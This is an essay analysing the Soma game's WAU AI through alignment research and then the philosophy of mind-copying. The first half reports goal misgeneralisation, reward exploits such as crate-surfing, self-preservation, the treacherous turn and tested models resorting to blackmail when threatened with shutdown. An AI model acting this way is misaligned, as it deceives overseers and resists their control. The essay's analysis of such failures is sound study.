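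A system can also change its own circumstances. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a simple grid world earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned it more reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave more of them standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every one.

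Something similar happened on PATHOS-II. The comet had left no refuge outside the station, and the sea creatures that the WAU's gel had altered then made the outside deadly. Fewer people were also left alive each month while the WAU improved its methods.

Ross's phrase "redefining its protocol" could also mean that the WAU replaced its goal after the comet. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that an AI has no reason to change its goal if it expects the change to make the original goal less likely to be achieved. On this view, Ross was probably watching the WAU change its working rules while keeping the same goal, for example by dropping duties that no longer served that goal. But Bostrom limited the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and nobody knows whether the WAU had one.

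### Could it have learned the wrong goal from good instructions?

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue something its makers did not want. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in a small game. An agent gained a point for every apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster ran into it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned no points. The researchers trained it in rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long rounds.

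The scoring in that game was correct, but the agent had never had to tell "collect shields when there are monsters" from "collect shields". The WAU could have made the same mistake. Carthage might have rewarded it for the right thing, keeping workers safe and well. But as long as injured workers could go to hospital, the ones who lived mostly recovered, so a WAU that had learned only to keep people alive would have passed the same tests.

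Signs of distress would not necessarily have corrected the WAU. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues' agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always chose the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points with nearly every step. It did much worse than if it had moved at random.

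This diagnosis explains the gel, the robots and the sleepers about as well as a misspecified goal does, but it also assumes that the WAU learned its goal from examples. No document describes any training. The crew write of a "protocol", which sounds like something a person wrote down, and Ross can alter the WAU's biological code directly through the needles around its core. However, Ross complained in the same undated log that "we can't trust a machine to know, to understand what it means to be". He was blaming the WAU's grasp of its task more than the wording of that task.

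The two failures can be hard to tell apart even in a real system, where, unlike in Soma, researchers can ask the people who made it. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralisation. The model had trained mostly on innocent questions, so it might have learned to be informative whatever the question was. But they also noted that OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness when judging answers during training. If the raters had therefore preferred harmful answers, the training itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's makers, who could only guess, and they left the question open.

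The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. Carthage may have written a vague protocol that the WAU then extended in a way nobody wanted. But a misspecified goal is the simpler explanation, because Ross's questions show gaps in the protocol and nothing shows how the WAU was taught.

### Was the WAU just bad at its job?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "capability misgeneralisation" for cases where a system acts incompetently in new conditions. Shah and colleagues also saw this when they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, failing to pursue any goal, even a wrong one.

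Some of the WAU's failures look like mistakes. Its altered gel ruined complicated machinery, and the two men at Tau stayed unconscious. The explosion of the black boxes at Omicron, which killed the whole staff while the WAU was repairing one corpse, was probably an accident too.

But the WAU was also very good at some things. It made perfect copies of minds when Catherine could make only flat ones. It rebuilt Ross with his memory and will intact. By June 2103 it had also found a better place for a copy than a robot, because the Vivarium could house one in surroundings that matched the copy's memories. Yet the WAU later put Robin Bass into a robot outside Theta. If it used the scan from her 26 August session with Catherine, it did so at least ten weeks after Catherine had taken the Vivarium apart.

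If the WAU had wanted its copies to be well and only lacked a method, it would have had good reason to build more Vivariums, whereas a robot would do just as well if it only counted running minds. The WAU may have lacked the parts for another Vivarium, or lost the design when the crew dismantled the Vivarium it had built, but its choice of robots is still hard to put down to clumsiness alone.

The blog AmbiGaming Corner takes a position between these explanations, arguing that the WAU has no clear understanding of what humanity is and so follows an incomplete program. These are different faults, because learning more about people might correct a misunderstanding, while a machine with an incomplete goal might understand people perfectly and carry on as before. The standard reply to the objection about Bostrom's smiles makes the same point.

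*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains why extra skill can make matters worse. Some systems plan by predicting what each action will lead to and judging how good the result would be. Better predictions will stop such a system from blundering, but if its judgement of results is biased, they only help it reach bad results more reliably. A more skilful WAU might have saved the staff of Omicron, but might also have filled the station with copies much faster.

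The WAU's acts therefore need more than one explanation. Poor skill accounts for Omicron and the ruined machinery. A misspecified goal better explains why the WAU deliberately kept people and copies going in misery, and the comet explains why this began when it did. Eames's suspicion of "a carefully programmed mercy killing" fits least well, since the WAU went to such lengths to prevent people from dying.

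### The paperclip maximiser

According to Kotaku Australia, the WAU was partly inspired by a thought experiment about an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Kotaku says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came up with the thought experiment and that Bostrom popularised it in *Superintelligence*. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)* also credits Yudkowsky, and says he first mentioned it on the Extropians mailing list.

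The dates are closer than this suggests. The earliest known mention is in a post by Yudkowsky from 11 March 2003, which refers in passing to an AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his 2003 paper at a conference that opened on 28 July, but he must have written it some time earlier. The paper, which came out eleven years before his book, explains how such a machine might come about. It cites Yudkowsky for two other ideas but credits nobody for the paperclips. It is still unsettled which of them thought of the idea first.

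In Bostrom's version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. This is a misspecified goal. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose makers give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to people. That is much closer to goal misgeneralisation. The most famous example in the field can therefore be read as either kind of failure, as the WAU can.

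Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the WAU has a goal that is about people, and it keeps everyone it can alive. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to do so, because it treats a human body as a supply of atoms and a possible threat. A closer comparison is the AI, described on LessWrong, that measures human happiness by smiles and covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Such a goal starts from something people do care about and goes wrong because it captures so little of it.

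Yudkowsky has compared a nearly correct goal to a telephone number with one wrong digit, which is as useless as any other wrong number. The WAU may be worse than this comparison implies. In the invented example, a paperclip maximiser would kill the worker, which has a value of 0, while the WAU's choice has a value of −8. If some lives are worse than death, an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way can do them more harm than one that does not care about them at all.

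Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains a warning that fits the WAU better than the paperclips do. He wrote that a mistake in the goal might lead "more subtly" to a false utopia, which people now think desirable but which has lost things essential to human flourishing. This fits the sleepers at Theta rather well, if they really are dreaming of their old lives, but it doesn't fit the robots because they are too obviously wretched.

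The WAU also resembles the paperclip factories in how it spread. IEET describes a failure that Bostrom called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI with an innocent goal converts everything within reach into equipment for pursuing it. The gel's spread through PATHOS-II looks similar, and Ross wrote that the heart of the WAU had taken over a large part of its chamber. But if this was infrastructure, nobody found out what all of it was for.

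### Did the WAU protect itself?

Instrumental self-preservation means staying in operation for the sake of some other goal. An AI can do this without fearing death or valuing its own existence. Bostrom told Salon in 2014, in an interview that Kotaku Australia quotes, that a paperclip maximiser would make sure nobody switched it off "because then there would be fewer paper clips". The same reasoning holds for nearly any goal, and it would have applied unusually strongly to the WAU, which ran the station's climate control and life support. If the WAU had been switched off, the people it was trying to preserve might well have died.

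Players who believe that the WAU reasoned this way point to Omicron, where the staff's black boxes exploded just as Raleigh Herber was leaving to poison the WAU. 1-1is0 argued that the WAU had no choice, because Herber would have killed all the personalities stored inside it and doomed mankind. This makes sense if the WAU was counting minds, since it would have given up the staff of one site to save everybody else. But the explosion was more likely a side effect of the WAU's attempt to revive Ross.

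The WAU's treatment of Ross is also hard to explain as self-defence. According to SOMA Wiki's *Core Isolation Laboratory concept art*, Ross spoke to Herber telepathically while his body lay at Omicron, and told her about Alpha and the plan to destroy the WAU. The WAU was rebuilding him throughout this time. If it had known what he was doing and wanted to protect itself, it could have left him dead.

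Later, Simon walks up to the core with the same poison in his suit, and the WAU does not stop him from putting his arm in. This may have more to do with game design than with the WAU, since a player who could not reach the core would have no decision to make. Within the story, though, the WAU fails to defend itself when it is in the most danger.

Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still shut it down, then drops the pretence once it is strong enough to resist them. The WAU had good reason to protect itself, but there is little evidence that it acted on that reason. Some of its history could be made to fit the pattern: it behaved well before the comet struck and outside controls were removed, it took scans from the pilot seats without telling anyone, and Catherine thought that the Vivarium looked like a trap. But the WAU rarely told anyone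 anything, and it let its gel run down the walls in view of the whole crew, which an AI hiding its intentions would have avoided.

### How far the likeness to real systems goes

If Ross is right about the protocol, the WAU has one overriding instruction. Today's large language models work differently, learning from enormous quantities of human writing. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that such models absorb the patterns of how people deal with each other, from cooperation and mutual aid to threats and coercion. Training with human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but does not remove the others, so a model under pressure may fall back on whatever people have done in similar situations.

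Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere have tested language models in simulated dilemmas. Many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals conflicted or when somebody threatened to shut them down, and some did so after acknowledging that it was unethical. When every option caused some harm or broke a rule, models often chose the one that advanced their assigned objective.

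This is the closest parallel to the WAU's position after the comet, when it too had only bad options and took the one that served its goal. But the models could state the principle they were breaking, while there is no sign that the WAU recognised any principle against what it did. The dilemmas were also artificial, and some researchers have warned against reading too much into them. Sornette and colleagues themselves reject the idea that the models were pursuing alien goals, and think they were copying what people do when they have leverage over somebody and a lot to lose. Imitation is a poor explanation for the WAU's behaviour, because a person in its place would probably not have filled Upsilon with screaming robots.

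Systems that learn by trial and error from a score are more like the WAU in this respect. Wolf-Brenner describes a 2020 experiment in which AI agents played hide and seek in a simulated world. The hiders built shelters, and the seekers learned to get over the walls by surfing on top of crates, using a quirk in how the simulation handled movement. Their wins counted under the program's rules, though nobody had meant the game to be played that way. The WAU similarly keeps people "alive" in ways nobody intended, but its errors hurt people.

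The structure gel has no counterpart in Bostrom's disasters, which depend on a superintelligence that can outwit everybody and invent whatever technology it needs. The WAU shows no such intelligence. It cannot keep two men at Tau awake or explain itself to the crew. But the gel runs through the whole station, and the WAU can control it from a distance, using it to repair machines and raise the dead. With only ordinary pumps and ventilators, a controller with the same goal could have kept some dying people alive for longer than they wanted, but it would have needed the crew's help to do much more.

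## Does copying a mind save the person who is copied?

When the WAU, and later Catherine, scans someone, the person who sat down in the chair and the copy who wakes up share the same past. Whether copying saves anyone depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and on whether being the same person is the right thing to care about.

### Simon's three scans

In Toronto, Munshi tells Simon that the scan will hurt about as much as having his picture taken. Two people come out of the scan, 89 years apart. Simon-1, who is still dying, gets up, goes home and meets Munshi again on 20 May to discuss a treatment plan of diet changes and exercise. Simon-2 opens his eyes at Upsilon expecting to see Munshi. He remembers the car crash and the chair but nothing of the 30 days that Simon-1 lived after the scan. The player continues as Simon-2 and does not play the rest of Simon-1's life.

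After the copy at Omicron, two Simons are alive, a few steps apart. Both remember Toronto, Upsilon and Theta, and both expected to wake up in the deep-sea suit. Only Simon-3 does, and the player's point of view moves to him.

At Phi, Simon-3 sits down expecting to wake up on the ARK. Simon-4 wakes up there instead, with every memory Simon-3 had when the upload finished, and believes everything went to plan. This time the player stays with Simon-3 and moves to Simon-4 only after the credits.

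The ending works because the player has twice sat down for a scan and woken up as the copy. Calixto argues in *It's Always Heads* that the player's experience continues without a break even though the picture jumps from Toronto to the sea floor, so moving from one Simon to another feels like living a single life. Critical Video Game Studies' *Othering Through Continuity* adds that players take whichever body they control for the true Simon. They can pity the man left at Omicron, but they think of him as somebody else. At Phi, they are left behind as he was.

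Simon's own mistake is easier to forgive than many players allow. As far as he can remember, every scan has moved him. He sat down in Toronto and woke at Upsilon, then sat down at Omicron and woke in the suit. The Simons who stayed behind could not pass on their memories of staying. Anybody at the end of a chain of copies would remember every scan as a success, however many people the scans had left in chairs. Catherine had told him at Omicron how it really worked, but her explanation did not match what he remembered.

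### The coin toss

The crew were calling the scan a coin toss months before Simon woke. In "The Coin Flip", one of the *SOMA Short Stories*, Peter Strasky gets up from Catherine's chair in tears and says that he has lost it. When his turn comes, Baxter Rogers calls it drawing the short straw. Before her own scan, Robin Bass told Catherine that the toss made her nervous, and Catherine replied that she wished people wouldn't think of it like that. According to Tampere University, the later Catherine knows the idea is false and uses it to keep Simon going. Kotaku Australia treats the 50/50 chance as real.

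Nothing in a scan is random. Before Strasky sits down, it is certain that a man with his memories will get up from the chair and that another will wake when Catherine runs the scan on the ARK. A probability of one half would require some further event, such as Strasky's mind either leaving his body or staying in it, but a scan only makes a recording.

The people at Theta had good evidence that a scan does not move a mind out of its body. *Timeline of events in SOMA* lists 30 people whom Catherine scanned there, and all 30 were still in the chair afterwards. If a fair coin had decided whether each mind left its body, the chance of all 30 staying would have been about one in a billion. A believer could reply that some of the minds did leave, and that the person who got up was a new one who wrongly thought he had lost the coin toss. But that person would have the same memories and the same disappointment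 either way, so nobody could ever tell which had happened.

It makes more sense to speak of odds after the scan. In *The coin toss revisited*, a thread on Frictional's forum, GhylTarvoke (2017) asked players to imagine a round room with two identical chambers. You walk into chamber A, the room spins, and a perfect copy of you appears in chamber B. In one version, the person in B then drops dead and the person in A walks out into heaven. In the other, their fates are reversed. Another player, Abion47, would enter the room only in the first version, and pointed out that neither version involves chance, because the rules fix who dies. Yet even if both occupants know everything that will happen in the room, neither can tell while it spins whether they are the original or the copy. They have the same memories and see the same walls, so each could reasonably put the chance of being the copy at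 one half.

Abion47 agreed that identical rooms would produce this uncertainty but denied that it arises in Soma, because the chair and the copy's surroundings look so different that everybody knows at once which one they are. This is usually true, but Simon-2 spends his first hours believing he is the man Munshi scanned. Bass's copy, in a robot on the seabed, has looked around and still thinks she is on the ARK.

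Even in this form, the odds need not be 50/50. If somebody runs a scan *n* times, *n* + 1 people remember sitting down, and before looking, each should put the chance of being the one in the chair at 1/(*n* + 1). Bass's scan went onto the ARK and into the robot, so her chance of being the one in the chair was one in three. Simon-1's was lower still if the simulations were conscious, since Munshi meant to try out treatments on the copy. These odds don't help a person who has yet to sit down, because they know exactly who they are and that somebody with their memories will be left in the chair.

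### What the player wants and what Simon can want

Jenelle Salisbury, then a graduate student in philosophy, wrote about the launch on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2018. Before she pressed the button, she knew that one Simon would stay and another would go. She told herself that both were her, but she still badly wanted to be the one who went.

She explains that this wish makes sense for a player. A first-person game can show only one Simon at a time, so the player can reasonably ask which one they will see next. But nobody is watching the world through Simon's eyes as a player does. Once one Simon is at Phi and another is on the ARK, there is no further fact about where "he" went. The game can therefore show what it is like to be each successor, and how strongly it seems beforehand that there must be an answer about where he will go, but it can't show one viewpoint becoming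 two, because the player's viewpoint has to follow one Simon or the other.

Salisbury concludes that it would be irrational for Simon-3 to wish he had been the one who uploaded. If the two had swapped places, a Simon would still be at the bottom of the sea, feeling exactly as he does. This is a good answer to his complaint that Catherine tricked him out of a place. It is a weaker response to his misery, since he is alone in the dark and has good reason to want to be somewhere else.

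### Is any of them Simon?

Young (2016), in *SOMA EP10*, observed that people come to these questions with an idea of what a person is, and find it obvious until they meet somebody with a different one. Young cares much more about whether a person's thinking continues accurately than about which cells it runs on. The survey that Catherine's team wrote for the ARK leaves the question open. The answers listed on SOMA Wiki include describing the new existence as "a direct continuation of my previous self" and as something that has nothing to do with that self.

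The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a case very like the launch in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine records every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the recording to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. A later scanner does not destroy his body, so Parfit can talk to his replica, but the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Parfit argued that dying while his replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find it nearly as bad as ordinary death.

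Parfit's main argument uses a thought experiment about fission, in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, he would have survived with it. But he cannot be both people, because they are two and may lead separate lives, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he is neither. Parfit thought it would be absurd to regard this as death, since either half alone would have been enough to save him. He concluded that we have reason to care about whether somebody in the future will be psychologically continuous with us, with memories, intentions and a character that come from ours. We mistake this for caring about identity because normally only one future person is continuous with us.

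If Parfit is right, Simon-1 got something worth having when he let Munshi keep the scan, because Simon-2 continued all of his mental life except the last month. At Phi the gap is only seconds, and nearly everything Simon-3 hoped to save is on the ARK. Catherine takes roughly this attitude when she insists that nothing went wrong. But unlike Parfit's traveller, Simon-3 is not about to die, as far as he knows. He is as closely connected to the man who will be sitting in the dark tomorrow as he is to the copy on the ARK, so before the launch he had good reason both to look forward to the ARK and to dread Phi.

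Other philosophers think that a person is a living organism. In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson argued that each of us lasts as long as bodily processes such as metabolism, breathing and circulation continue, regardless of our memories. If a surgeon moved your cerebrum into another head, only an organ would have moved, and you would remain in your original body. By this standard, Simon Jarrett died in June 2015, and no scan ever split him into two people. Simon-2, a chip in Imogen Reed's corpse, has false beliefs about its past, and the ARK carries nobody who ever lived on PATHOS-II.

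Olson's view gives the clearest answer about the coin toss, but it doesn't settle whether the copy's future should matter to the person who is copied. Simon-2 makes plans and is afraid, whether or not he is Simon. Olson allowed that our practical concern for the future might follow our minds even when our identity does not, and someone who accepts that could still be glad of the ARK.

Munshi, in old age, holds a similar view in *SOMA Short Stories*. He tells a journalist, Mackrell, that a person is a mind, a body and the experiences of the two in a particular time and place. A machine running the scan would be "a new entity thinking he was Simon". Mackrell asks whether it would mean nothing if the copy said it was happy. Mackrell thinks he would accept a copy of his own wife: "Even if it wasn't her, it would be us." Munshi is not persuaded. Mackrell's position is close to Parfit's, since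 he accepts that the copy is somebody else but does not think he would care about that.

A third possibility is that one person can branch into two. Michael Cerullo, in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), argued that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even in several places. Simon-2 and Simon-3 would then both be the man who sat down at Omicron. This fits how each of them feels, but it conflicts with the ordinary logic of identity. If both are the man who sat down, they must also be the same man as each other, even though one can kill the other and survive.

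David Lewis offered a way round this in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He treated a person as a whole life made up of stages, and held that two lives can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, at least four Simons sat in Munshi's chair, one for each path the later copying would take, and nobody could have told them apart. Lewis's account avoids contradiction, but it makes the number of people in a room depend on what happens decades later. It also offers the best case for describing a future scan as a coin toss, because if several people share the chair, perhaps each can wonder which of them he is. But they also share every thought, so it is hard to see how one could wonder this separately from the others.

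### Sarang's continuity

None of these views includes a way for the person in the chair to escape. Mark Sarang thought a person could escape by dying at the moment of the scan, a theory he called continuity. He explained it to Catherine in an interview on 9 July 2103 and killed himself in the chair three days later.

In a passage that GhylTarvoke quotes, Sarang began from the reasonable point that the body replaces its cells throughout life and nobody thinks we lose our persona as a result. GhylTarvoke turned this into a dilemma about two transporters. Both take a traveller apart atom by atom and rebuild the traveller elsewhere, but the first uses the same atoms and the second uses different ones. Someone who would step into the first but refuse the second has to explain why the atoms matter when the body exchanges them all the time.

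Abion47 replied that cells change gradually and that a scan does not take the person apart. The second point is stronger because it holds whatever one thinks of transporters. When the scan ends, the copy is finished and the person in the chair is still alive. The copy will wake with the same memories whether the original dies in a minute or in 40 years, and there is no connection between them that could transfer anything when the original dies.

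A player called Mudbill pointed out that some of Sarang's followers died some time after their scans, when their copies might already have been awake. A mind that crossed over at death would then have to replace one already living on the ARK. Mudbill also noted that the Sarang on the ARK would remember planning to kill himself, find that he had arrived without doing so, and conclude that killing himself was unnecessary. Bass had one copy for the ARK and another in a robot, and no account of continuity explains which of them she should have woken up as when she died.

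A commenter on Young's *SOMA EP8* gave the theory a more careful interpretation, in which the original and the scan are identical at first but then grow apart, so somebody who waits too long no longer feels that the scan is them. Dying at once would leave only one person with a claim to be Sarang. Parfit's fission argument also counts against this version. If the copy on the ARK already has what matters in survival, it has it whether or not the original is still alive in Theta, so the death only ends a life that could have continued as well.

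Louise Meuron, Nathan Grau, Gavin Finley, Astrid Krier, Bass and Guy Konrad also killed themselves after their scans. That makes at least seven suicides among the 30 people scanned at Theta. LP Archive says that Bass believed in continuity and attributes the other deaths to Sarang's example, but there is less about their reasons in the surviving documents. Belief in the coin toss may have contributed to the harm. When Strasky thinks he has lost, he feels condemned to die on the station while a luckier self escapes, and he asks Catherine about killing himself. She asks him not to, and he promises. If he had been told clearly that the person scanned always stays behind, he would have been disappointed before the scan, but he would not have felt afterwards that he had just missed being saved.

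### Simon-2 in the chair

Calixto asks whether shutting down the unconscious Simon-2 would be mercy, murder or suicide, and notes that the choice doesn't affect the rest of the game. Salisbury killed him so that he wouldn't wake in a dreadful place and think the scan had failed. The writer at Kotaku Australia did the same, and admitted that the decision was easy to make as the Simon who survived.

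In *SOMA EP14*, Young (2016) saw nothing wrong with there being two Simons, but thought it wrong to make one who was doomed. Simon-2 cannot follow the other Simon into the abyss and is stuck in a single room with a monster at the door. On this view, the fault lies with Catherine, who knew what would happen and let Simon think he would be moved rather than copied, but it remains unclear what the player should do next.

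Parfit's view makes an early death seem less serious. Simon-2 has lived for only moments since the scan, and Simon-3 carries on everything before that, so by dying Simon-2 would lose about as much of his past as a man who forgets a few minutes. He would also lose whatever future he has, though it is bleak. But he agreed only to a new body, and nobody asked him about dying. The best evidence of what he would have wanted comes from Simon-3, who is later left behind at Phi after being copied himself. Simon-3 begs Catherine not to leave him alone and doesn't ask her to end his life. That is some reason to think Simon-2 would have wanted to wake up, though Simon-3 has been left behind for less than a minute when he says this and may be there for a long time.

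The player's decision about whether to kill Simon-3's earlier self also looks different in hindsight. A paper from Tampere University raises the possibility that Simon-3 might go back to find him. Nobody can operate the Climber from the abyss, so Simon-3 would need help getting up, and the only person who might provide it is the earlier self, whom the player may have killed.

### Waking Brandon Wan

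Before Omicron, Simon and Catherine treat a copy much more casually. They need a security code to use the submarine at Theta, and the people who knew it are gone, but the station still has their scans. Gamepressure's *Theta station* explains that the player picks a crew member from a list, loads the scan into a simulation and lets Catherine ask for the code. Brandon Wan knows it, but he panics because the last thing he remembers is sitting down in Catherine's chair, and now he is somewhere else. So they stop the simulation, change the setting and restart him from the beginning.

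A simulated copy of the scan room finally works. The Escapist's *Keep Continuity in SOMA to Finish the Theta Cipher Puzzle* describes how the player also fetches a recording from Wan's quarters so that Catherine can speak to him in the voice of his partner, Alice Koster. Wan thinks the scan has just ended as usual and tells Catherine the code.

Young thought this was a fairly clear case, because Simon and Catherine upset Wan for about twenty seconds to survive, and he would not remember it. A commenter called Daemian Lucifer disagreed, arguing that they kill one man and start another each time, rather than resetting Wan's memory. Catherine makes it worse at the end by dropping the pretence and apologising, so the last Wan learns he has been tricked just before she switches him off.

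Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* helps to separate the two complaints. Dai imagines 100 identical simulations of the world running in step. Their owners can either shut down 99 of them or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100, with a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one either way. Dai would rather shut down the 99 and guesses that most people would too, which suggests that we see little loss in ending a copy while an exact duplicate carries on. Dai points out that this preference conflicts with a utilitarianism that counts each individual separately and adds up the total.

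Wan's copies begin from the same scan but diverge as soon as one of them sees a different room or hears a different question. They have only seconds to diverge, so if Dai's intuition is sound, very little disappears when a run ends. But if Wan panics for twenty seconds in each of three failed attempts, there has been a minute of panic, and the fourth Wan's calm does nothing for the first three. Young is probably right that the deaths matter less than they sound, but the distress still counts even if no later copy remembers it.

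### How far real brain mapping has got

Nobody can yet make anything like Munshi's scan. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion connections, and recordings of its neurons made while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and by the end of 2025 nobody had mapped even a whole mouse brain in such detail. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a working copy would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. To make these maps, researchers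 cut dead brain tissue into thousands of thin slices and photographed them under electron microscopes. Unlike Munshi's scan, this process would not leave the original person alive.

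## What does the WAU get wrong about life?

Whoever a copy turns out to be, somebody has to live the life that copying produces, and the same is true when the WAU repairs a body. Five cases from PATHOS-II show what that life can be like. The WAU was responsible for four of them. The fifth, Sarah Lindwall, is kept alive by ordinary medical machinery, so her case helps show whether a person can be kept alive badly without something like the WAU.

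| Case | Living body | Conscious mind | Bearable life | Consent | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Azzaro | Yes, with artificial lungs | Yes | Doubtful | None recorded | Can talk but not move |
| Carl Semken's copy | No | Probably | Doubtful | No | Almost none |
| The dreamers under Theta | Yes | If they really dream | Unknown | No | None outside the dream |
| Johan Ross | Yes, after repair | Yes | Unclear | None recorded | Yes |
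| Sarah Lindwall | Yes | Yes | No longer | Probably, then withdrawn | Can ask Simon for help |

In all four cases, the WAU provided a living body or a working mind, and it seems to have settled for one where it could not manage both. Grip's description of its standard as "breathing and thinking" is a little generous, since Carl's copy does not breathe and nobody knows how much the dreamers think. There is no record of the WAU asking any of them for permission. Only Ross can go where he likes, and he tries to have the WAU destroyed. SOMA Wiki attributes these omissions to the lack of any definition of "an acceptable mode of Human existence".

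### Being alive and having a life

In *The End of Life* (1986), the philosopher James Rachels distinguished being alive, which is a matter of biology, from having a life, which means having a history, with plans, attachments and things one cares about. Rachels thought that being alive matters mainly because having a life depends on it. In the seventeenth century, John Locke made a related distinction between a human organism and a person, a thinking being that can consider itself as the same self at different times.

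Amy still has a life in Rachels's sense, though little of it is left. According to LP Archive, she liked to sketch and had a lover, Dominic, who died on the surface. By the time Simon finds her, she is conscious but unable to move. "Nothing is allowed to die," she says, and the anonymous essay *Why SOMA Matters* takes the line as a summary of the whole station. The two men at Tau who never wake are alive but do not have a life in Rachels's sense.

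Thomas Nagel argued in the essay *Death* (1970) that merely staying alive as an organism has no value to the person. He thought nearly everybody would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma, then dying 20 years later without waking. If he is right, the WAU did the men at Tau no good by keeping them alive unless it could eventually wake them. It may have been able to, because it had brought Ross back from a similar state.

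Carl's copy has the opposite problem. It has Semken's history and attachments but no living body, and it doesn't know the body is missing. In dialogue quoted in *Why SOMA Matters*, Simon asks the robot whether it is human. It answers sarcastically, "Was it the body that gave me away?" and waves its single metal arm as proof. Semken could hardly have agreed to be copied, since he died before anyone knew that the pilot seats were taking scans. He had recently unplugged a robot that believed it was his colleague Gavin Finley, which suggests he would have refused.

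### Does the robot feel anything?

Grip told Game Developer that hurting someone is wrong because it gives them a very bad experience, and that nobody wrongs a metal can by kicking it. He then asked why he should care whether robots are hurt if he is sure that they cannot have experiences. The condition "if I am sure" matters because each of us observes only our own experience and has to infer everybody else's, which philosophers call the problem of other minds.

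John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that because other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I am in pain, they probably feel what I feel. Soma separates these two kinds of evidence. Carl's copy has a machine's body but behaves like a man in pain, while the dreamers have human bodies and show almost no behavior. A student essay from Aarhus University, *Pulling the Plug on Your Preconceived Human Self-Awareness*, observes that players therefore feel for the machines and recoil from the creatures that still look partly human.

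The player can restore power to the communications centre with a switch near Carl's robot or with one upstairs that carries warnings. *Why SOMA Matters* says that the robot's screams settled the question of its humanity. Screams alone are poor evidence, because a recording could produce them. A better reason to think the robot human is that it runs a copy of Carl Semken's mind, so whatever goes on inside it resembles what went on inside him. That will not persuade anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue. An essay on the website 421 counters this view with Hilary Putnam's suggestion that a non-organic system could have the processes we know from organic ones, and recalls that Descartes once dismissed animals as automata.

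This kind of uncertainty is a reason for caution. If there is a fair chance that the robot suffers, hurting it for convenience takes a serious risk with somebody else's experience. The WAU may have judged this better than the people did. If the player 1-1is0 is right that it counts every running copy as a person, it at least took Carl's copy seriously. AmbiGaming Corner's *Completely WAUd* (2021) notes that Simon, by contrast, still sees a sharp line between humans and programs at this stage. But the WAU left Carl's copy lying on the floor. TV Tropes points out that some copies shut down under extreme stress, whereas Carl's can be in great distress and keep functioning.

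### Are the dreamers better off asleep?

The sleepers under Theta include Alice Koster, who had promised to help build the ARK, and Javid Goya, one of the men from Delta. If their dreams are pleasant, it is harder to say what they have lost.

Robert Nozick invented a case for this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You will seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and you will not know it is an illusion. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your next experiences. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do things, not merely experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and a body in a tank is not brave or kind or anything else. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

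Koster's case is an argument against hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Hedonism's two main rivals explain his loss in different ways. On a desire theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and Koster wanted to help with a real satellite. On an objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and a false friend in a dream does not provide friendship.

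The experience machine argument is less secure than it once seemed. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed it by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. 46 per cent chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, compared with 87 per cent when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. People's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine may therefore partly reflect a preference for the life they already have. The dreamers' position is closer to the prisoner's, since anyone who woke up would be in a ruined tunnel with monsters.

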